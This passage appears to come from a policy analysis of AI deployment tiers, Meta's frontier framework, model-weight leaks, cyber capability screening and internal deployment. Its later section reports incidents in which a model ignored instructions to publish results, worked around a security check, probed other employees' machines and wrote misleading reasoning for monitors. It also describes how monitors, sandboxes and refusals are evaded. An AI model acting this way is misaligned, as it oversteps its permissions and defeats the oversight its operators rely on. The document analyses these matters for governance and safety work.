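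No catastrophe followed the leak, and it may even have helped Meta by making LLaMA the model that hobbyists and small companies learned to use. In July 2023 Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most commercial use. Meta's good fortune is poor evidence about leaks today, because LLaMA was a weak model by 2026 standards and Meta could hardly have made it do what a model at the "high" threshold can do.

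### Early customers and the miqu leak

The second case involved paying customers. On 28 January 2024 an unknown user uploaded a language model called "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face without saying where it came from. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of models from Mistral, a French developer that then sold its best models only through an API. Three days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was Mistral's and wrote that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. He said it was an old model that Mistral had trained on top of Llama 2.

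The leaked copy was quantised, meaning its weights were stored less precisely to make the file smaller. This slightly lowers quality and makes the model easier to run. It also makes further training awkward, but users soon converted the files to a format suited to training and published their own variants. Mensch suggested, apparently in good humour, that the uploader might consider giving credit, and did not publicly demand that the upload come down.

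Mistral had also watermarked the copy with a hidden mark that could show where it came from. A watermark can help a developer find out which customer broke a contract, and it may deter some people from leaking, but it doesn't let the developer take back a leaked file. The miqu case also weakens the idea that a business relationship is safer than an academic one. The customer presumably had a contract and a reputation to protect, but the employee who leaked the model had different incentives.

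Since then, no leak of a major language model by an approved recipient seems to have been as well documented as these two. This is only mildly reassuring, because developers now publish many good models, so there is less to gain by leaking one. A spy or criminal who stole a valuable model would also have good reason to keep quiet, whereas the people behind the LLaMA and miqu leaks wanted others to have the files.

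### When the list grows to thousands

Meta's definition of limited deployment sets no maximum number of partners, and the list of partners can grow for good reasons. For example, Meta may offer defenders, including widely used open-source projects, special access to a model skilled at finding software flaws. There are thousands of such projects, and many have volunteers all over the world.

If the partners hold weights, the risk of a leak grows with the number of partners. Let *p* be the chance that any one recipient leaks the weights, and *n* the number of recipients. If they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If vetting is excellent and *p* is one in a thousand, that chance is about 1 per cent with 10 recipients, 63 per cent with 1,000, and 95 per cent with 3,000. Nobody knows the true value of *p*, and it probably rises as the list grows, because a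 developer can't get to know the thousandth applicant as well as the tenth.

A long list of partners is less worrying if they have only a login. A partner who shares a password exposes the model until the developer notices and blocks the account. The risk then resembles that of a closed release, in which the developer expects some users to be hostile. A sensible point to change the plan is when the developer can no longer say who each user is and why it trusts them. For weights, that point comes much earlier; under the rule, it is the first copy.

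### Outside testers with early access

Developers often let outsiders try a model before its launch. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking service, had early access to Muse Spark, Meta's first Muse model, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Muse Spark scored 52 points on the service's full set of tests, fourth-best among the models the service had tested.

Early testing by outsiders is hard to place in a tier. The testers aren't staff, and they may not have the "final version" that a limited deployment involves. Meta's glossary defines "development" to include evaluating a model before deployment, so this testing probably counts as development rather than as any of the five tiers.

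The choice of tier should depend more on what testers receive than on what the arrangement is called. An outside expert who helps test a model before safeguards are added may need a version that refuses nothing, and for a few weeks could have a more dangerous model than any customer will ever get. The right minimum is therefore to plan for a limited deployment, with vetted people, named accounts and an end date. Giving testers a login is also much better than giving them a copy of the weights, though a dishonest tester could still use the output to train an imitation. Artificial Analysis's full run produced 58 million tokens (words or parts of words).

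### One model in an app and a private preview

Meta announced Muse Spark in *Introducing Muse Spark*, dated 8 April 2026. The Decoder reported that at release the model was live in the Meta AI app and on the meta.ai website, while select users got a private preview of the API. Taken separately, the app was a closed release and the preview looks like a limited deployment.

Both routes led to the same model, so the rule requires planning for the closed release. The preview still matters, even though its users were a small group compared with the public. Its API gave each of them more freedom than a chat app would. With an API, people can write a program that sends thousands of requests overnight, connect the model to their own tools, or hide it inside another product.

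A developer should therefore test what users can do on each route, even after it has chosen one tier for the model. Meta's rules on cyberattacks take a similar approach. For both its own apps and API deployments, Meta tries to bring out a model's abilities by giving it extra tools and supporting software. If Meta followed this rule for Muse Spark, its tests would have covered the preview's users reasonably well.

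Meta's published conclusion is narrower. In its safety report of 28 April, Meta judged that safeguards had reduced catastrophic risks to acceptable levels "for release in Meta AI". That sentence doesn't mention the API. This may just be loose wording, but it leaves unclear whether Meta accepted the risk of both routes.

It is also unclear how Meta chose the select users. They were vetted partners if Meta checked their identities and purposes, but only early customers if it picked them because they were promising customers. The distinction lost its importance within three months. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July through a public preview of the API as well as in Meta AI, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Muse Spark (Meta AI)* (2026).

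### Whether a public API is a closed release

Meta defines a closed release as one in which models are "released widely in Meta products" and are not available to partners with open weights. A public API clearly meets the second condition, because the weights stay on Meta's servers, but it is less clear whether it meets the first. If a travel agency builds a booking assistant on Meta's API, its customers use the model through something that most people wouldn't call a Meta product.

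There are good reasons to read the phrase broadly. In the same document, Meta lists "ads and other business products" among its products and services, alongside Facebook and WhatsApp, and an API sold to companies is a business product in the ordinary sense. Meta's rules for testing safeguards also treat API access as part of closed deployment. The other tiers fit badly because a public API isn't internal, its users are neither vetted nor limited to a set percentage, and Meta doesn't publish the weights. A narrow reading would leave one of the most common ways of selling AI outside all five tiers, so Meta's promise of a preparedness report would not apply to it.

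The Muse Wonder launch doesn't settle the matter, because Meta also put the model in Muse Code, a coding tool that is a Meta product by any reading. Help Net Security reported that the more capable Muse Wonder Full went to Muse Code subscribers. Only a frontier model that Meta sold solely through its API would test the wording.

The narrow reading does highlight a practical difference between Meta's own app and a public API. Meta recommends that a person confirm any irreversible action before the model takes it. Meta can build that step into its own app, but the travel agency has to build it for itself and might leave it out to make booking faster. A public API is almost certainly a closed release, but a developer planning one should assume that some customers will ignore its advice.

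### Weights promised after an API launch

Mistral released Mistral Large 4 in two steps. On 6 October 2026 it opened a preview through its API and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. In Meta's terms, the model was a closed release or something narrower for those 23 days, depending on who could join the preview, and has been an open release since.

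Few people will run Mistral Large 4 at home, because it has about a trillion weights and all the examples in its model card use eight graphics processors. The hardware requirement is a weak barrier, though, since anybody can rent eight processors by the hour. The licence lets users retrain the model and use it commercially, but companies need a separate agreement with Mistral to offer it to others as a service.

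Under the four-question rule, Mistral should have planned for an open release by 6 October at the latest. It could still have watched how people used the API and fixed the problems it found, which is an advantage of releasing in two steps. But three weeks is a short time to discover a serious problem, and a company that has announced a date is under pressure to keep it. If the company runs the tests suited to open weights only after the announcement, the results may arrive too late to change anything.

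However, a developer that has promised to release a model by a certain date can still delay it, if it is willing to disappoint people. Özcan and colleagues recount that in July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model, gpt-oss, to do more safety testing. OpenAI retrained the model to carry out malicious tasks, concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available, and then released it.

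Mistral acknowledges that Large 4 could make real attacks easier and says it adapted its safeguards accordingly. In Mistral's own tests, the model refused 96.6 per cent of malicious requests about cyberattacks. This figure is much less useful for judging the published weights than for judging the API, where everyone used the model as Mistral had trained it. Özcan and colleagues found thousands of "uncensored" versions of open models on Hugging Face, hundreds of them made from gpt-oss, and they note that removing safeguards takes little skill or money.

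Mistral also gives selected partners, such as the security firm Orange Cyberdefense, a specialised variant. The rule applies to each version separately, so this variant can be a limited deployment even though the main model is open. The restriction can protect only what the variant adds. Keeping the variant private is useful if it has extra skill, but not if it has only been changed to answer sensitive questions, because people can already make that change using the public weights.

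A developer should start planning for an open release once it intends to publish the weights of a particular model, whether or not it has told anyone. Vaguer plans to open later models need not affect the choice of tier. When Muse Spark came out in April, Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, spoke of "plans to open-source future versions", and The Decoder noted that the model itself had no open weights. The weights Meta published in October belonged to a later version, which PyTorch calls Muse Spark 1.2, so it was reasonable to plan for a closed release in April.

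### Verdicts and doubts

The names in the second column follow Meta's definitions as closely as they allow, and the third column gives the tier to prepare for.

| Case | Name | Plan for | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud company hosts a model sold through an API | Closed release | Closed release, after checking the host's security | The host's staff might copy the weights, and contracts are mostly private |
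| A cloud company hosts weights that are already public | Open release | Open release | Very little; the licence restricts sales, not possession |
| Weights run on a customer's or government's own machines | Limited deployment if the recipients are few and vetted | Open release, unless the hardware prevents copying | Isolation hinders theft but also monitoring |
| Only approved researchers get the weights | Limited deployment | Open release | The rule may block research that needs the weights |
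| A vetted list grows to thousands of logins | Limited deployment at first | Closed release once the developer can't account for each user | Meta gives no maximum number |
| Outside testers get early access by login | Probably development, not deployment | Limited deployment | Testers may have a version without refusals |
| Muse Spark in an app and a private API preview | Closed release | Closed release, with tests of both routes | Preview users could do more with the model than app users |
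| A public API and no other Meta product | Probably closed release | Closed release | The definition mentions only "Meta products" |
| Mistral Large 4, with weights promised within weeks | Closed release or narrower, then open release | Open release from the start | The developer could still delay or cancel |

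## Testing a model for its planned tier

A developer can decide how to test a model once it has picked a tier. A model whose weights will be public needs harder tests than one that stays on the developer's servers, because outsiders will be able to do more with it. The rules described here come from version 2 of Meta's framework. Meta has probably replaced that version but, according to Help Net Security, still used that version's ratings for Muse Wonder in October.

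### From the plan to the decision

Meta starts by writing down how it plans to deploy the model. In the first version of the framework, Meta (2025) listed only three options: internal deployment, limited release and full release. The plan also covers the model's expected skills, the kinds of input it will accept and the computing power it will need. Meta uses this plan to pick a reference class, a group of comparable models from inside and outside the company. During training, Meta compares the new model with these models, and the results can trigger further tests.

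Meta decides what to test for by holding workshops with experts to develop threat scenarios, which describe how an AI model could help cause a catastrophe. In one scenario, a model helps an attacker break into a company's network, gain administrator access, move from machine to machine and steal the company's most valuable secrets, with much less money or time than the attack would take today. A catastrophe falls under the framework only if it meets four criteria. Meta must be able to identify and simulate a path to it, the harm must be devastating, nobody could cause it with existing tools other than general-purpose AI, and the damage must be immediate or impossible to stop once it has begun. Meta's other safety processes cover harms that build up gradually.

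Meta next tests the model, typically without its safeguards. A model that refuses every hacking exercise scores zero whether or not it knows how to hack, so Meta may train a "helpful-only" copy that refuses nothing. The first tests are sensitive ones, meant to show that a danger is absent. If the model does well on them, Meta moves on to more realistic and expensive tests, such as attacks by human experts or uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet, textbooks and older AI models. Meta also keeps some tests away from the staff who train the model, so that they can't train it to the test, even by accident.

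Testing can itself be dangerous. In early August 2026, Muse Spark 1.1 attacked a real company during an evaluation by the security firm Irregular, according to Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg*. A good test of hacking skill needs a capable model, hacking tools and something to attack, so the developer has to make sure the model can reach only the practice target.

Two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, use the results to assign a risk threshold. Meta then adds safeguards and tests those too. For some dangers it has numerical targets, such as a minimum share of dangerous biology questions that the model must refuse or answer safely. It then assesses the remaining risk, usually through another threat-modelling exercise that considers how much the model could still contribute to each scenario with these safeguards in place. Meta also treats incidents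 involving similar models as evidence in this assessment.

Finally, either executive can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the deployment. The 2025 version left this decision to an unnamed "leadership team", so version 2 makes it clearer who is responsible. But the Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, also runs Meta's AI effort, so he has an interest in launching its models. Mark Zuckerberg has since announced that Meta's board will decide whether new models meet safety criteria the board has approved, according to Reporter.gr's *Πέντε πράγματα που πρέπει να γνωρίζετε για το μανιφέστο του Ζάγκερμπεγκ* ("Five things you should know about Zuckerberg's manifesto"). This would help with the conflict of interest, although the directors will presumably still depend on Wang's staff for the test results.

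Developers don't always clear a model for its planned tier right away. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, Wang has written that Meta delayed the launch of Muse "for months" to put safety first. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the framework contributed to the delay.

### The thresholds before and after April 2026

Both versions have three thresholds, but Meta changed the definitions as well as the instructions.

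| Threshold | 2025 version | Version 2 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate ("moderate or lower" in version 2) | The model gives no significant help towards a threat scenario. "Release" | The model has relevant skills but could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario. "Deploy" |
| High | The model gives significant help but does not enable any scenario. "Do not release"; reduce the risk to moderate | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. "Deploy with mitigations", once validated safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
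| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment. "Stop development" | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk there. "Develop with Mitigations" |

In version 2, a model "substantially contributes" to an outcome if it is a material factor, and "uniquely enables" the outcome if it is the essential controlling factor. A model that saves competent hackers several weeks of work could be a material factor in their attack, but it would be the essential factor only if the attack depended on it. Meta made the first standard, which is easier to meet, the main one for both the high and critical thresholds. A model can therefore reach the critical threshold without being essential to any attack, if developing it further would already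 be dangerous.

The definitions became stricter, but the instructions became more permissive. The change at the high threshold is smaller than the labels suggest. Meta had already written, next to "Do not release", that it would implement safeguards to reduce the risk to moderate levels, and a moderate model could be released. The older text therefore implied that a high-risk model could be released once safeguards had lowered its risk, and Version 2 makes this explicit. A model like Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta released after safeguards had lowered its rating, could probably have been released under either version.

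At the critical threshold, the 2025 version required a pause while Meta looked for any remaining barriers to the catastrophe. If Meta found some, it could add new threat scenarios to the framework and rate the model again. Otherwise, development had to wait for adequate safeguards. In version 2, the table of thresholds allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which is vague. The explanation below the table is stricter and allows Meta to continue only after completing its risk assessments and validating safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. If Meta follows that passage, it would still have to keep a model on hold if it can't make it safe.

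Meta also dropped its limits on who could access a dangerous model. In 2025 it restricted access to a "core research team" at the high threshold and to a small number of experts at the critical threshold. Version 2 has "heightened access controls" for the weights at both thresholds but no comparable limit on how many people can have access.

Meta doesn't seem to have published its reasons for any of this. In version 2, Meta promises to justify each modification in the change log, but the log lists the new instructions without a justification. In its April blog post, Meta called the new version "more rigorous" and wrote that it strengthened deployment decisions, but did not explain why it had removed "Stop" and "Do not release". Perhaps Meta expected the easier standard to put many more models in the high category and did not want that category to sound like a ban. That would be a reasonable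 argument, but Meta should have published it.

The case against the change is that a ban is easy for outsiders to check, because they can see whether a company has released a model. "Deploy with mitigations" is much harder to check, because an outsider has to judge whether the safeguards work using evidence that Meta collects and may redact. The people at Meta who judge that evidence also want to ship the product. Under a label like "Do not release", whoever wants an exception has to justify it.

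The 2025 version gave little detail about how Meta would reach its ratings. Within days, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that there were "No details on risk assessment". Version 2 contains a weaker promise to stop, but it describes what Meta will test in much more detail, with a few numerical cut-offs and a promise to publish test results.

### How the tier changes the test

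A model's planned tier affects both capability tests and safeguard tests. Capability tests measure what the model can do when testers bring out its best performance, a process called elicitation. Safeguard tests measure whether an attacker could get past the protections. For both, testers need to know what users will be able to do, and Meta explains this most clearly in its rules on cyberattacks.

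| Access | Model in the cyber capability tests | Attacker in the safeguard tests |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The base model | No example given |
| Meta's own apps, or an API without fine-tuning | The model with added software and tools | Someone with API access who uses the best known tricks |
| An API with fine-tuning | The same, plus a fine-tuned version | Someone who can also train the model further |
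| Open weights | The same, plus a fine-tuned version | Someone who can also train the model further |

Scaffolding is added software that lets a model run commands, keep notes and retry after a mistake. Meta promises to fit this software to the task and to give the model a generous text budget, up to the limit of what it can take in or until more text stops helping. It also reads the records of failed attempts. If a model fails to break into a server because the test software cut off its command halfway, the failure is not evidence about its hacking skill.

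Building a more complex system around a model doesn't always change its risk rating. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version of Muse Spark that coordinates several agents while it works on an answer. Meta tested this version in all three risk areas and concluded that it remained at the same thresholds as the original.

When Meta tests safeguards for closed deployments, it assumes a competent attacker who types clever requests, gives the model examples to imitate, or runs a program to search for jailbreaks, which are wordings that get past the model's refusals. If users can fine-tune the model, the attacker can also retrain it to stop refusing.

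A fine-tuning API gives customers some of this power without giving them the weights. An attacker might, for example, train the model on records of a thousand successful break-ins. Meta therefore tests a model with a fine-tuning API much as it tests an open one, training it in the dangerous subject to estimate the upper limit of its abilities.

The developer can read the uploaded examples and delete the copy. These are safeguards, so it makes sense to leave them out when measuring what the model can do, but they should count later, when the developer assesses residual risk. They also have limits, because an attacker can disguise harmful examples as harmless ones, and a developer with thousands of customers will inspect most of the examples by machine.

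For internal use, the cyber rules require only a test of the "base model", even though Meta's own staff can give the model tools and may be able to retrain it, which gives them at least as much freedom as a paying customer. "Base model" often means a model that has finished its first round of training and can't yet follow instructions well, but Version 2 doesn't define the term, and Meta may simply mean the model without extras. Either way, the test could underestimate what an employee with good tools can do with the model.

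The cyber rules also omit limited and controlled deployments. A controlled deployment takes place in a Meta product, so the rules for Meta's apps should cover it. The right test for a limited deployment depends on whether the partners get a login, a fine-tuning API or the weights.

The tier matters less in the other two areas. For chemical and biological weapons, Meta looks for the upper limit of what both the base model and the planned product can do. For loss of control, it starts with the same simple checks for every tier. One is whether the model can consistently complete programming jobs that would take a professional two hours or more. Another is whether it can carry out a second task with a conflicting aim while doing the first one well. A model that passes either check moves on to harder tests, such as whether it can do the work of a senior research engineer or evade a monitoring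 system unnoticed. Using the same checks for every tier fits Meta's view that loss of control is about equally likely in any type of deployment.

### A worked example with the cyber screen

Meta's cyber tests begin with "simple" challenges in the style of capture the flag, in which the model must exploit a flaw in a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. Each challenge has one target and few defences, and the model gets no step-by-step guidance. If the model's pass@10 score is below a cut-off in every category of challenge (Meta's example is 75 per cent), Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower for the two scenarios that involve breaking into networks and finding unknown software flaws. Meta assesses large-scale scams separately.

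Pass@10 is the chance that a model solves a challenge at least once in ten independent attempts. If *p* is its chance of success on one attempt, it fails all ten with probability (1 − *p*)^10, so:

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)^10

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to sell a new coding model through an API or publish its weights. In its best category of challenges, the model with added tools solves each one on 10 per cent of its attempts. After fine-tuning on hacking exercises, it succeeds on 15 per cent. These rates are illustrative.

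| Planned deployment | Version tested | Success on one attempt | Pass@10 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API without fine-tuning | With added tools | 0.10 | 1 − 0.90^10 = 65% | Moderate or lower |
| Open weights, or API with fine-tuning | With added tools and fine-tuning | 0.15 | 1 − 0.85^10 = 80% | Provisionally high |

The cut-off corresponds to a success rate of about 13 per cent on a single attempt. A fairly small gain from fine-tuning can therefore change the result, even though the fine-tuned model still fails most of the time. The cut-off is sensible for a first screen, because a computer program can easily make ten attempts and only one has to succeed.

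Under Meta's rules, the developer could release the plain API as far as these two scenarios are concerned, but it would have to hold back the open release until it had run more complex tests. The fine-tuned model would keep its "high" rating if, for example, it broke into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alarm, or wrote working code to exploit a critical flaw in popular software. If it couldn't do anything of that kind, the open release would also be rated moderate or lower.

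The formula assumes that every challenge in the category is equally hard, which is unlikely. Suppose the fine-tuned model succeeds on 30 per cent of its attempts at half the challenges and never solves the other half. Its average is still 15 per cent, but its pass@10 is only about 49 per cent, because ten attempts don't help with a challenge it can't solve. A developer should calculate pass@10 for each challenge and then average the results, because putting the average success rate into the formula gives too high a score.

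Chance also affects the score. If a category has 20 challenges and the developer gives the model one set of ten attempts at each, a score of 75 per cent means solving 15 of them. A model whose true pass@10 is 65 per cent would score at least that high about one time in four, and a model whose true pass@10 is 80 per cent would fall short about one time in five. Version 2 sets no minimum number of challenges and no margin of error. A careful developer could repeat the tests when a score is near the cut-off, or run the complex tests after any score above a lower threshold, such as 65 per cent.

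Meta's list of escalation rules also appears to contain a drafting mistake. Under the first rule, Meta moves on to complex challenges if a model scores "below" the 75 per cent threshold in any category. But the second and third rules imply that a model that meets the threshold is provisionally high until it has taken the complex tests, and that a model that doesn't meet it needs no further testing. Meta almost certainly meant to give the complex tests to models that meet the threshold, since it would make little sense to give the hardest tests only to the weakest models.

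### One rating or one per deployment

The worked example gives one model two ratings, but Version 2 is inconsistent about whether that is possible. In the general rules, Meta describes thresholds as an assessment of "the overall risk associated with a Frontier AI", and a model counts as moderate or lower only if it could not substantially contribute to a catastrophe "across plausible deployment and development scenarios". But in the cyber rules, Meta rates a model as high "for the given deployment scenario" and blocks only that deployment.

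If the coding model can have only one rating, it is rated provisionally high as soon as an open release is plausible, and the developer can't sell it through the API yet either. If each deployment has its own rating, the developer can start selling API access at once. A single rating is safer, but it gives the developer a reason to declare that it has no plans to publish the weights. It could then call an open release implausible and skip the fine-tuning test.

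The passages would be consistent if the rating before safeguards applied to the model and the residual risk applied to the deployment. Meta's practice partly supports this reading, since its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* concludes that the residual risk was acceptable for the model's "deployment within Meta AI". But this reading doesn't fit the cyber rules, where the rating varies with the deployment even before Meta adds safeguards.

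For cyberattacks, it seems best to follow the more specific rules and rate each deployment separately. Protection against theft should be an exception, because a thief who stole the coding model's weights could fine-tune them as freely as someone who had downloaded them. The developer should therefore guard the weights according to the model's rating as an open release, even if it only sells access through an API. Meta links the security of the weights to the risk threshold but doesn't explain which rating counts when a model has more than one.

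### How other developers link tests to deployment

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model by what it can do. The rating is High if the model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up unprecedented new ones. OpenAI chooses which dangers to track by nearly the same criteria as Meta, but also requires that a danger be measurable. The planned deployment appears to matter mostly after this rating, when OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are sufficient. The difference from Meta's approach is smaller in practice, because OpenAI may reassess a model before publishing the weights or letting customers fine-tune it. OpenAI also retrained gpt-oss for malicious tasks, which resembles what Meta promises to do before an open release.

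Google may skip its assessment for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers, so whether a model is tested can depend on who receives it. Meta makes no such exception for limited deployments, but it doesn't specify the tests for them.

Anthropic has moved away from tying its risk assessment to a single launch. *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026. Anthropic now puts less emphasis on whether a model crosses a capability threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. It regularly publishes Risk Reports that cover all its models, and a system card for each new model. If a new model is significantly more capable than the last, Anthropic must discuss how it affects the previous Risk Report. This approach can account for dangers that build up across several models, but it makes it harder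 for outsiders to predict which test result would hold back a release.

Anthropic still tests against specific thresholds. Before it released Claude Mythos 5.1, it examined whether the model could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team needs to design and deploy a new chemical or biological weapon, and concluded that it could not. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the public evidence for this conclusion depends heavily on labor-intensive tests, which are slow and expensive to repeat. A developer can rerun a set of hacking puzzles overnight after fine-tuning a model, but it can't easily repeat a study with human experts for each tier it is considering.

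## Internal deployment: use inside the company

A company's staff can start using a model before the company has finished testing it. Google's main risk assessment, for instance, is due only before the first external deployment, so its engineers can usually use the model earlier. Internal deployment is the most restrictive of Meta's tiers, but the people in this tier often have the company's strongest model, with fewer refusals and more access to computer systems than customers get.

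### Why internal use is risky

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Her account relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, but she also gives a public example. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years.

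Mills also reports a debate about whether to keep the strongest models for internal use instead of releasing them. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Withholding them would prevent misuse by customers, but it would leave the most capable models in the tier that outsiders know least about.

Testers need a model without its usual safeguards, but other employees may get one simply because the company trusts them. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two research fellows who have written with researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, say that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". They are well placed to know, but their general impression doesn't show how often this happens.

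Internal deployment can create risks beyond the bad answers a customer's chatbot might give, because an engineer's agent may have access to the company's systems. It may be able to read source code, start training runs and act under the engineer's name. If the agent helps to build the next model, its mistakes can carry over into that model. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

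Meta thinks loss of control may be about as likely in internal deployment as in any other tier. This follows from its analysis, which concentrates on two means of control: understanding a model before deployment and overseeing it in operation. A model could weaken the first by behaving better in tests than in real work, and the second by disabling the software that monitors it. It could do either without help from an outsider. Meta gives no numbers to support its comparison between tiers and describes its analysis of loss of control as "nascent".

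### OpenAI's pause in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes the best-documented case of a company stopping its own staff from using a model. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. The company allowed limited, monitored internal use, and staff then saw behaviour that the company's existing tests had missed.

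In one evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a significant improvement. It was told to post the results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the contest's rules call for posting them on GitHub, a public code site. The model followed the contest's rules and published its method, despite restrictions meant to keep it off outside networks. Earlier models had given up when they met the same restrictions.

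OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record submissions cite it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. Publishing a trick for training small models is fairly harmless, but a secret would have been no easier for OpenAI to take back.

In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful private solutions to its problem, and it tried to get hold of them. A security check blocked the attempt, and the model worked around the check. It said openly that it was doing this, both to the user and in its reasoning, so a monitor that read the reasoning could have caught it.

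OpenAI paused internal access and made several changes before restoring it. It turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models were worse at retaining instructions during long sessions, and trained the model to retain them better. It also gave users a clearer view of what the model had done and when a monitor had intervened.

The new monitor reviews the model's whole sequence of actions, because a series of acceptable steps can have an unacceptable result. For example, an agent can leak a password by opening a file, copying a line and sending a message, all of which are routine actions. If the monitor detects a possible attempt to get around a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. This relies heavily on users, who may want the task finished and could get used to dismissing alerts.

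To check these safeguards, OpenAI reran a small set of internal tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. They missed, for example, the model exploring other machines without a good reason, including other employees' machines, which it failed to enter. They also missed a command that could have stopped every program the model had permission to stop, though the command timed out. The low rating seems fair given the harm done, but less fair given what the model attempted.

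OpenAI then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention for several weeks. It published neither a detection rate nor the number of tasks it reran, and it noted that rerunning a task doesn't always produce the same behaviour. The lack of observed cases is only moderate evidence that none occurred, since OpenAI's monitoring could have missed some.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing in the same month, so safeguards that apply only when employees use a model for their work would not have covered the attack. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the attack showed why the company should not rely only on sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments that limit what a program can reach.

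### Safeguards for staff use

The first safeguard is a test before anyone gets access. The July case suggests that this test should last as long as the tasks that staff will give the model, because a model that behaves well for ten minutes may still misbehave during ten hours of work. Meta gives two example targets for models that pass its early checks for dangerous skills in this area. They should score at least 40 per cent on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50 per cent on Agent Misalignment, which tests for harmful behaviour by agents. These limits look lenient for a model that can use a company's internal systems, although such test scenarios are often more likely to provoke misbehaviour than ordinary work is.

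A company can also grant access by role. Programmers who want help with code need only the ordinary version, and only a few testers need the version that refuses nothing. Google relies on background checks and access restrictions to stop staff from misusing a model for weapons or cyberattacks, and considers further measures unnecessary for now. That may be adequate against deliberate misuse by employees, but background checks don't prevent a model from misbehaving during legitimate use.

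To address that problem, companies log what agents do and use software to review the logs. OpenAI monitors all internal deployments in which a model uses tools, for example to run programs. Some of this monitoring covers the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, the company has added a system that checks every token as the model produces it and escalates anything worrying.

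Monitoring a model's reasoning works only if the written reasoning is accurate and complete. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the monitors. Outsiders can't check this claim, but OpenAI takes the problem seriously enough to measure how reliably monitors detect misbehaviour, both during training and before deployment. Records of a model's actions are harder to fake than its explanations, so a company should keep both.

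Limits on network access reduce the harm when monitoring fails. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection, isolates them from the underlying computers, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. But staff often need a model to reach other systems for everyday work, so at that stage OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on the model's training and controls around it.

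Meta has an incident response programme and is developing a confidential way for employees to report breaches of its framework, with protection against retaliation. Reports will ultimately go to the company's governance staff, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. The last two also decide on deployments, so an employee who thinks they approved a model too early would be reporting the decision partly to the people who made it.

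### Protecting the weights from theft

A thief who copies a model's weights avoids all these safeguards. Protection against theft is usually measured by the five security levels that RAND, an American research institute, defined in 2024. Each level describes the strongest kind of attacker a developer should be able to stop. The table pairs RAND's levels with Google's recommendations for the whole industry.

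| RAND level | Attackers the developer should stop | Where Google recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Nowhere |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | With extra measures, for models that give serious help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Models that have substantially accelerated AI progress |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Models that could fully automate the work of any AI research team at Google |
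| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nowhere |

Google's "2+" is level 2 with extra measures, which may include a dedicated insider-risk team, identity checks for people with sensitive access, and staff who look for intruders around the clock. At level 3, Google would add measures to stop any one person from accessing the weights alone. Level 4 further isolates the weights and improves security at data centres.

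Google requires only security level 2+ for a model good at cyberattacks, even though state agencies would want to steal it. It argues that defenders could adapt after a theft and that stronger security would hold back innovation too much. A model that can do AI research gets more protection because a thief could use it to build even more powerful models.

Companies' claims about their own security are vaguer than these levels. Google writes that its security may often exceed its recommendations, but it also allows itself to fall below them if its protection matches what others give similar models. If every company followed that rule, they could all stay at a low level. Google admits that its recommendations will help little unless the whole field adopts them.

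Meta promises a baseline of controls against theft and tampering without naming a RAND security level. At the critical threshold, it promises protection only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", a condition it doesn't attach at the high threshold, where the danger is lower. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic aimed to stop most thieves, including organised criminals, but the policy did not cover the most sophisticated insiders or targeted operations by states.

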